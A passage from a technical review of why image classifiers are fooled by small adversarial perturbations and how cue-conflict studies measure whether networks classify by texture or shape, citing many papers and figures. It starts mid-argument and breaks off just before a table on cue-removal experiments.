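Suppose an attacker may change the two cues by a combined distance of 0.2. The most damaging attack changes each cue in proportion to its weight, so B changes by almost 0.2 and A by only 0.005. This lowers the total by $0.2\times\sqrt{1^2+40^2}\approx8.0$ and moves its mean from 5 to about $-3$. That is 1.34 standard deviations below zero, so accuracy falls to about 9%.

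A classifier that used only A would be right 84.1% of the time, because its mean is one spread above zero. The attacker can lower that mean only to 0.8, so accuracy falls no further than 78.8%. The same arithmetic gives the figures for two other classifiers:

| Classifier (invented example) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $A+40B$ | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| $B$ alone | 97.7% | 2.3% |
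| $A$ alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| $A+B$ | 86.4% | 79.3% |

The attacker's budget counts a shift of 0.2 equally on either cue. Relative to the natural variation in the images, though, it is only a fifth of a spread on A and four spreads on B. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this mismatch determines how vulnerable the classifier is. They give the attacker a penalty with weight $C$ for the size of the change, and work out how much the attack adds to the loss. Written out for each independent direction $i$, with spread $\sigma_i$, their result is

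$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

Directions in which images naturally vary little add the most to the loss. If $C$ is 800 in the example above, A adds 0.0025 and B adds 3. For a fixed total amount of variation, the added loss is smallest when the images vary equally in every direction.

In this model, adversarial training leaves the learned means unchanged but makes the classifier treat each cue as noisier than it is. The effect is greatest for cues with little natural variation, so B loses most of its weight. B need not lose all of its weight, because a classifier that weights the cues equally does slightly better than one that ignores B, both on ordinary images and under attack (last row of the table).

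The model may also explain why perturbations made against standard networks look like noise, while those against adversarially trained networks often look meaningful. An attack changes the input in the direction of the classifier's weights. In the example, the weights of $A+40B$ are at 83 degrees to the line joining the two category means, so the attack hardly makes one kind of animal look more like the other. For $A+B$, the angle is 39 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but only for the worst case.

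Neither cue in the example is foreign. The classifier fits claim (a) if people cannot see a shift of 0.2 in B, and claim (b) if they can see it but would pay more attention to the ears. The model does not support claim (c), because both categories are given from the start. The model is also limited to two simple clouds of images. It explains how useful but fragile cues could arise, but the evidence that photographs contain them comes from the retraining experiments.

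### Overfitting to wrong labels

A network can be fragile even when the only useful cue is obvious to people. Nakkiran made a task with all-black and all-white images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel, on a scale from $-1$ (black) to $+1$ (white), and gave 10% of the images the wrong label.

A simple classifier could average the pixels and check whether the result is above or below zero. Since every pixel is at least 0.9 from zero, no attack that moves each pixel by less than 0.9 could change its prediction. Nakkiran instead trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images, about 1,000 of them with wrong labels, until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, so it had learned nearly all the wrong ones. Moving each pixel by 0.01 was enough to change the network's prediction for almost every test image.

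The wrong labels help make the network vulnerable to small perturbations. A white image labelled "black" differs from the other white images only in its noise. To fit that label while still classifying nearby images as white, the network must change its output over a very short distance. Nakkiran suggests that the network learns the correct boundary early in training and later distorts it to fit the wrong labels. When he stopped training after a single pass through the images, the network was robust. This vulnerability requires both the noisy pixels and the wrong labels.

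This network already had the right cue and the right two categories, so its fragility supports none of the three claims. It did learn to respond to pixel noise that people would ignore, but that noise is unrelated to the category of a new image, so it isn't the kind of evidence that claim (a) is about.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that the result shows overfitting can cause adversarial examples. But overfitting is unlikely to be their main cause in photographs, because it can't easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks or why a new network could learn from them in the fixed-target experiment.

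### Interference between stored features

A layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each unit. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, say 100, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature will partly activate others.

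Suppose that feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf v_i$ and strength $a_i$. When a later layer reads the strength of feature $j$ from the activity $\mathbf h$, it gets

$$\mathbf v_j^{\top}\mathbf h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_j^{\top}\mathbf v_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. A typical photograph contains only a few of the things a network can represent, so most of the strengths are zero and the interference is small. But an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur in photographs.

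Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, and that the attacker can raise any feature by at most 0.05. Raising $j$ directly adds only 0.05. Raising the other 100 adds $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$, or ten times as much. All these features could have human counterparts, such as stripes, wheels or beaks, and the network would still misclassify the image because of how it stores them.

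In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first tested in small artificial networks whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without it.

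In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the effect in both directions by training small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, because networks store more features when the features rarely occur together. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, which suggests that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many are stored.

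Changing how often features occur also changes the test images, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change should make networks with more superposition look less vulnerable. They also adversarially trained new networks at each setting, which avoids part of the problem. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than standard networks trained on the same kind of data.

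#### A task with no hidden cues

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification task in which each category has its own block of input numbers. The correct answer is the category whose numbers have the largest sum, so the researchers could recalculate it after every attack and count only real mistakes.

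The network had to pass the input through a narrow layer. When this layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, the network could represent the categories as directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, the network became less robust as the number of categories per dimension rose.

Stevinson's team could also predict which perturbation would work best. To move an input from category $j$ to category $k$, it is

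$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(\mathbf w_k-\mathbf w_j)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights leading into the bottleneck, and $\mathbf w_j$ and $\mathbf w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two categories. The attack changes the evidence for a third category to the extent that its direction overlaps with the difference between these two. Attacks found by the usual search came close to the prediction. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations.

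This is the clearest example of a vulnerable network with no foreign features. It also changes what it means for a feature to be non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness by how a feature responds to changes in the image, but according to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature may be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the category, and fragile in one where it interferes with those directions.

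The same account may explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features the same way, apart from a rotation, the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other. Stevinson's team varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, because networks tend to separate features that often occur together. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the categories, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

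#### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a bottleneck just before the category scores. When an attack made a model classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They measured how well the overlap between category directions predicted these side effects, leaving out the two categories the attack was aimed at. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

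Part of this trend probably comes from the measure itself. Any attack that raises "car" above "truck" must move the activity at least partly in the predicted direction. Two dimensions leave much less room than ten for movement in other directions, so even a poorly chosen attack on the two-dimensional network would show a fairly high correlation. That network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

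Ordinary networks may develop a bottleneck without anyone building one in. As the researchers strengthened weight decay, a common technique that discourages large weights, the number of dimensions the transformers effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But attacks also succeed where the correlation is low, so interference between categories in the last layer can't be the only cause. Interference might occur between other features in earlier layers, where it is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

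Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks. This would be expected if those networks had less superposition, but their activity might also be simpler in some other way.

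Gorton and Lewis's autoencoders also detected more active features in adversarial images. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images from a many-step attack activated 351. Images from a single-step attack activated only 128, so not every attack causes a large increase. Because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in these networks, they say they can't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

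#### Interference and non-robust features

Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (up to 0.2). Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while standard training dropped none at two of them. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition.

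Elimadi calls the weak features non-robust, but they differ from the other features only in being faint. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 with these settings. That is five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attacker could erase or imitate any of them. The result resembles the Gaussian example, in which adversarial training reduces the weight of a faint cue because the budget is large compared with it. It isn't evidence that people would find the features hard to understand.

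Gorton and Lewis also interpret the retraining experiments differently. They suggest that a perturbation activates useful features through interference, which is why a new network can learn from it. On this view, the perturbation need not contain a faint pattern that also occurs in real photographs of the target category. If they are right, the fixed-target result would be weaker evidence for claim (a) than it seems. However, the new network would have to develop interference much like the first network's, even though its training images look mislabelled. Stevinson's transfer results make similar interference plausible, but Gorton and Lewis did not test their explanation.

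These studies show that a network's vulnerability to small perturbations is not enough to conclude that its features are foreign to humans. They do not establish that real image classifiers use human features, since the artificial networks had understandable features because researchers chose the inputs.

### The range of images a network calls a cat

The theory most favourable to claim (c) concerns all the images to which a network would give a label, including images that no camera would produce. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For a category $c$ it is

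$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values, $p(c\mid x)$ is the network's confidence in the category, and $p_0$ is a threshold, usually 0.9. They sampled the set by starting with random noise and changing the pixels in small steps until the network's confidence passed the threshold.

To estimate how many dimensions the samples covered, they used a measure called the participation ratio:

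$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and $D$ if they vary equally along all of them. For a standard CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly, the ratio in each category was about 3,000 out of a possible 3,072. It was about 10 for the photographs. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network.

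The gap was even larger on ImageNet. The set of images that a standard ResNet-50 assigns to a category had over 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, while the set of photographs in a category had about 20. Since volume generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially more images to a category than people do, which they call exponential misalignment.

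It could also explain adversarial examples. If the images a network calls "cat" fill almost the whole space, a photograph of a dog must be close to one of them. To make this more precise, the researchers calculated the average squared distance from a random point to a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space:

$$\mathbb E[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

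Here $R_{\text{eff}}$ is an average radius. For CIFAR-10 images and the chosen radii, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. However, the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoid model therefore explains how extra dimensions bring a category closer, but not why perturbations within the usual budget succeed.

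#### Starting from noise

The 3,000-dimension figure depends heavily on how the researchers sampled images. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is already 3,072. A small change to a noise image is enough to make a standard network confidently classify it as a cat, and most of the original variation remains. The samples would therefore have close to 3,000 dimensions whatever the network had learned about cats. They do confirm that almost every noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

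Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs instead of noise and found slightly shorter distances to the "truck" set. This supports their claim that photographs are close to the wrong categories too. But the result is only about distance, so we can't infer from it how many dimensions the samples would have covered if they had all started as photographs.

The comparison with people is also flawed, because the figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes photographs in a dataset, not everything a person would call a cat, which includes drawings, blurred photographs and pictures covered in specks. Strictly, the human category also has all 3,072 dimensions, because someone who recognises a cat will still recognise it after an imperceptible change to any of the pixels. People do differ from the network in that they would reject nearly all the noise images, but the two dimension counts don't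 measure that difference.

#### CLIP and the gibberish prompt

Salvatore and colleagues found a similar result with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, whose cosine similarity measures how well they match. The researchers again started from noise and raised the similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". The samples had over 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528. A meaningless string of letters as the prompt gave a statistically indistinguishable result.

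An image counted as a match only if its similarity to the prompt was at least 0.6. Photographs that fit a simple prompt usually score about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. A typical photograph of a cat would not count as a cat, so the samples can hardly represent what CLIP ordinarily treats as a cat. People normally use CLIP by comparing an image's scores for several captions, not by requiring a score twice as high as a real photograph's.

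The gibberish result also weakens the link between dimensions and concepts. If a meaningless prompt has as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", the number is weak evidence of how CLIP represents bedrooms. It mainly measures how easily an optimisation program can push CLIP's response to an image towards any chosen text. That ease is still a serious weakness in CLIP, and it suggests that the problem isn't limited to networks trained on a fixed list of categories.

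#### Comparing 18 networks

If extra dimensions cause vulnerability, robust networks should have fewer of them. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had some form of robust training. The more robust networks did have fewer dimensions, and random noise was farther from their categories. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, many times that of photographs.

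We would expect part of this correlation from the sampling method. A robust network resists small changes, so the program has to alter a noise image more before the network classifies it as a cat. Larger alterations towards the same category make the samples more alike, which reduces their number of dimensions. The study did not change the number of dimensions directly to test whether robustness followed. The results therefore fit the theory that fewer dimensions make a network robust, but they also fit the theory that robustness reduces the number of dimensions.

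The appearance of the samples is more informative. Samples from standard networks looked like noise. A network that withstood 71.07% of attacks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these categories had some of its lowest dimension counts, between 80 and 140. A network that withstood 43.21% produced only unrecognisable images. Salvatore and colleagues judged recognisability by eye, whereas researchers studying model metamers, another kind of artificial image, test it on groups of people.

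These samples give claim (c) some support. A category that includes nearly every kind of noise isn't the human category "cat", even if the two agree on every photograph, just as Goodman's "grue" isn't "green". But standard training doesn't teach the network how to classify noise, and a CIFAR-10 classifier must divide its confidence among ten labels with no option for "none of these". Its answers may show only that training didn't determine how to label noise, not that the network has a different concept of a cat.

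### Consequences for the three claims

The theories differ in what they would imply if they were the main cause of adversarial examples:

| Theory | (a) Evidence people cannot see | (b) Different weight for visible evidence | (c) Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint but reliable cues | Supported if people cannot see the cues | Supported if they can | No support |
| Overfitting to wrong labels | No support, because the noise predicts nothing | No support | No support |
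| Interference between features | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Very large categories | Little bearing | Little bearing | Some support for artificial images, little for photographs |

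## Cue-conflict tests of texture against shape

Studies of texture bias test whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture, for example by an animal's outline or by its fur. People can see both of these cues, whereas adversarial perturbations are too small for them to see.

Researchers long assumed that networks recognise objects mainly by shape. In the usual account, the early layers of a network detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers combine the parts into whole objects. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck found some support for this in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016). They showed drawings of 61 everyday objects to three networks, which named about 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 points for grey drawings and by another 30 for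 silhouettes. Since a silhouette has no surface pattern, the networks must have learned something about shape.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ImageNet-trained models that learn a new category from a single example. Like people, these models grouped objects by shape more than by colour, although the strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The study did not test shape against texture.

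### Texture statistics and small patches

The first doubts came from research on how to describe a texture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, passed an image through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and recorded how strongly each feature responded at each position. They then calculated how often each pair of features responded together:

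$$G^l_{ij}=\sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}$$

Here $F^l_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. The table of these sums is called a Gram matrix. If feature $i$ responds to orange and feature $j$ to stripes, $G_{ij}$ is large for an image with many orange stripes. Moving the stripes changes the order in which the terms are added, but not the total.

To make a new sample of a texture, the researchers started with random noise and changed the pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the original. For natural textures, the result was almost indistinguishable from the original. When the original was an ordinary photograph, the result was a scrambled version that kept the local details but lost the overall arrangement.

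Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of the network's last pooling layer. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones, was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Discarding the positions of the features therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

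Surface patterns alone may still not be enough. In the last pooling layer of VGG-19, each unit receives input from a window wider than the image, so a single feature could respond to the shape of a whole animal. The Gram matrix would then record that the shape was present but not where it was.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, ruled out this possibility by building networks that can't see large shapes. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which most of the units that combine neighbouring positions now look at only one position. As a result, even the units in its last layers respond only to a small square patch of the image. The network classifies an image in three steps:

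1. It turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. It uses the same linear classifier on every patch to calculate how strongly that patch supports each category.
3. It averages the support over all patches and chooses the category with the highest average.

In symbols, the score for category $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x)=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathbf w_c^{\top}g(x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $N$ patches, $g$ turns a patch into its list of numbers, and $\mathbf w_c$ holds the weights for the category. Nothing in the formula depends on where a patch is. Brendel and Bethge point out that such a network would find more evidence for "bike" in a picture of five separate wheels than in a photograph of a bicycle.

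A BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of the image, and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, a network from 2012. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape. They don't show that texture alone is enough, because a 33-pixel patch can contain a small shape, such as the beak BagNets used to recognise flamingos. Ordinary networks can use the whole image, so they may also work differently from BagNets. To test this, Brendel and Bethge gave VGG-16 images scrambled by the texture method. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. But this scrambling method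 doesn't work for ResNets, and Brendel and Bethge found that distant parts of an image affected each other's influence more in deeper networks. VGG-16 may therefore be closer to a BagNet than other networks are.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues compared texture and shape directly. They first removed cues, and found that people recognised silhouettes and edge drawings much better than networks did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have done worse because the silhouettes and drawings looked unlike their training data, whichever cue they normally relied on. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

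The images came from style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) introduce in *Texture Modelling Using Convolutional Neural Networks* as an extension of their work on textures. A program adjusts the pixels to match both the activity that the photograph supplying the shape produces in a deep layer of a network and the Gram matrices of the picture supplying the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, including cats, elephants, trucks, clocks and ovens. For each category they collected ten photographs of objects on white backgrounds and three pictures of textures. The animal textures were mostly skin or fur, while the textures for manufactured objects often showed many of the same object crowded together. The researchers replaced any picture that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 misclassified, so all four networks could recognise every source picture before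 the researchers combined the cues.

The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, the two cues agreed, so the researchers analyzed only the other 1,200.

The study had nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials. Ten people took the main cue-conflict test, and each saw all 1,280 images. Each trial began with a small square, shown for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a noise mask for another 200. The main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2,200. The mask was meant to limit feedback between stages of the human visual system, since the networks process an image in a single forward pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.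 Participants were asked to choose the object they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

The networks saw the same images, and the researchers converted their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the 16 used in the test, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were as follows:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
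| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People's preference for shape didn't depend on the neutral instructions. Ten other people, told to ignore texture and report shape, gave almost the same answers as the first group. Another ten, told to ignore shape and report texture, still chose the shape much of the time, evidently because they found it hard to ignore.

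In another control, the researchers cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the texture bias depends partly on how the images are made. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises other objections, including that the style-transfer textures also carry colour and fragments of shape, and that clicking on icons may steer people towards shape.

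### The shape-bias score

The percentages in the "Shape" column are scores on a measure called shape bias. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

The formula excludes wrong answers, meaning those that match neither cue. Suppose a model gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 880 wrong ones. Its shape bias is $300/400=75\%$, although more than two thirds of its answers were wrong. A model with 900 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 80 wrong ones would get the same score. A program that picked one of the 16 categories at random would match each cue equally often and score about 50%, higher than any of the four networks.

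The number of wrong answers is large in practice. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report the figures behind the scores for networks that they trained on ImageNet:

| | Matched shape | Matched texture | Matched neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
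| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |

AlexNet has the highest shape bias in this table, but it is also wrong most often. It scores higher than ResNet-50 because it matched the shape more often and the texture less often. Its score is nearly 15 points below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues found, which suggests that the score can vary considerably between copies of the same design or between ways of running the test. All three networks still favour texture in both studies.

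The ratio can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If a model goes from 100 shape answers and 300 texture answers to 100 of each, its shape bias doubles from 25% to 50%, but it has only become worse at recognising textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, therefore argue that researchers should report both the ratio and how well a model recognises each cue.

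An independent experiment shows how much the scoring method can affect the result. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, for example covering a teapot in golf-ball dimples, and showed them to VGG-19. The network's top answer matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for 31. By the formula above, its shape bias is 56%. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two labels, however low they were, the texture label had the higher probability for 23 of the 40 images. Because the top answer matched the shape or texture for only nine images, neither result is good evidence of an overall preference.

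The kind of object made a larger difference. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. This seems reasonable because many animals share a rough body plan but differ in their coats, while a trombone has a distinctive outline. An average shape bias can hide such differences between categories.

### Stylized-ImageNet

If local patterns are enough to classify ImageNet, standard training may not have required networks to learn more about shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by making Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture no longer predicts the label. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. Two lemur photographs might get the brushwork of different paintings, while the outlines stayed largely intact.

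The researchers used a different style-transfer technique from the one used to make the cue-conflict images, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one technique.

After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22% to 81%. Its design had not changed. To check that the new images really lacked useful local patterns, the researchers trained BagNets on them too. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image:

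| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Every network is less accurate on the stylised images, and the drop is larger for networks that see only smaller patches. ResNet-50 lost about 14 points, while the BagNet with 9-pixel patches lost 60. Stylising must therefore have removed most of the evidence that fits in a very small patch.

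Stylisation didn't remove all local evidence. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches still had the correct label among its five guesses 48.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Small pieces of outline probably survive stylisation and help to identify the object. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images could have reached a shape bias of 81% partly by using such pieces, because the cue-conflict test counts an answer as a shape answer whether the network used the whole outline or just an ear. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that the score can also rise without any training. Removing the texture from the background of the test images raised it about as much as stylised training did.

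Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylised images transferred to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, while the standard network reached only 16.4% on stylised images. The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers started the stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

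They also argue that relying on shape makes networks more accurate and less sensitive to distortion. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised and ordinary images together, then on ordinary images alone, labelled 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly with its first answer, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. It also located objects in photographs better. Training on stylised images alone lowered first-answer accuracy to 60.2%.

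The evidence on whether shape bias protects networks from image distortion is mixed. The network trained only on stylised images coped better than the standard one with noise and changes in contrast, but worse with several kinds of blur. Across 15 kinds of distortion, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. Training on stylised and standard images together lowered the score to 69.3. This improvement may come from the greater variety of training images rather than from shape bias, which should also have helped the network trained only on stylised images.

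### Data, architecture and the weight of each cue

The change from 22% to 81% shows that the design of ResNet-50 doesn't force it to rely on texture over shape. Hermann and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these figures to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small ones (the texture). Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to do so.

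Shape bias ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% among four networks trained on ImageNet, so design still has some influence. Texture bias is not limited to ImageNet, since Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs. Ordinary photographs seem to contain enough local evidence to make texture a successful cue, although larger models and other training methods can change how much a network relies on texture or shape.

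The cue-conflict results support claim (b), that networks weight evidence people can see differently from how people weight it. They don't support claim (a), because elephant skin is as visible as the outline of a cat. People in the experiment saw both cues and usually answered according to the shape.

They also give little support to claim (c), that networks lack human categories or have categories of their own. All four networks had correctly classified every source photograph and texture picture, and the test allowed only 16 answers, all human categories. A single forced answer can't show whether a network that called the picture an elephant had also detected a cat. Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks contain more information about shape than the networks' answers reveal, so a network can represent a shape and still classify the picture by its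 texture.

The answers of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 suggest that networks do not ignore shape entirely, which makes claim (c) less plausible. The network gave an answer other than the texture category for 51.6% of the images. If those answers had been spread evenly over the other 15 categories, about 3.4% of all answers would have matched the shape. In fact 11.7% did, so shape influenced the network's answers, even though they matched the texture more often.

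## Tests that remove or rearrange visual cues

A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" is classifying the image by texture rather than shape. In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always indicate the same class, so the network's response to images where they conflict may reveal little about how much it depends on either cue.

Suppose a network needs 4 units of evidence to recognise an animal, and a typical photograph supplies 6 from texture and 5 from shape. The network always classifies cue-conflict images by texture, so its shape bias is 0%, but it could lose either cue and still classify the photograph correctly. Another network that also needs 4 units might get 3 from shape and 2.9 from texture. Its shape bias is 100%, yet it misclassifies the photograph if either cue is removed.

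*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, is based on this distinction. They also criticise the cue-conflict test, objecting to the shape icons that people clicked on and to the stray colours and contours in the textures. They point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does.

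### Texture in the background

The background objection is the easiest to check. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that started with a white background in each cue-conflict image and gradually restored the original texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background texture grew stronger.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded out the background of images and tested whether models matched each image to one with the same shape or one with the same texture. Every model matched by shape more often as the background faded. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs still matched more often by texture until the background was completely clear, and even then it favoured shape only slightly. A ResNet-50 trained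 without labels, using a method called DINO, matched by shape nearly 100% of the time.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi and colleagues masked the background of the images shown to 86 models and found a large, consistent rise in shape bias, so the original scores partly reflect how much of each picture the texture covered. But masking the background did not make an ordinary ResNet-50 choose shape as often as people, who overwhelmingly did so even when texture surrounded the object.

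### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert's team avoided conflicts altogether. They damaged one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained:

- **Global shape:** they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also cuts through smaller parts such as ears and wheels.
- **Texture:** they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so that fine surface detail fades while sharp edges stay.
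- **Colour:** they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Volunteers and 12 networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. The volunteers saw each picture as briefly as in the cue-conflict test, then chose a category label or "not clear". For each kind of damage, the team's statistical comparison of people with the basic ResNet-50 had a sample of only four per group. The table gives accuracy on the damaged pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

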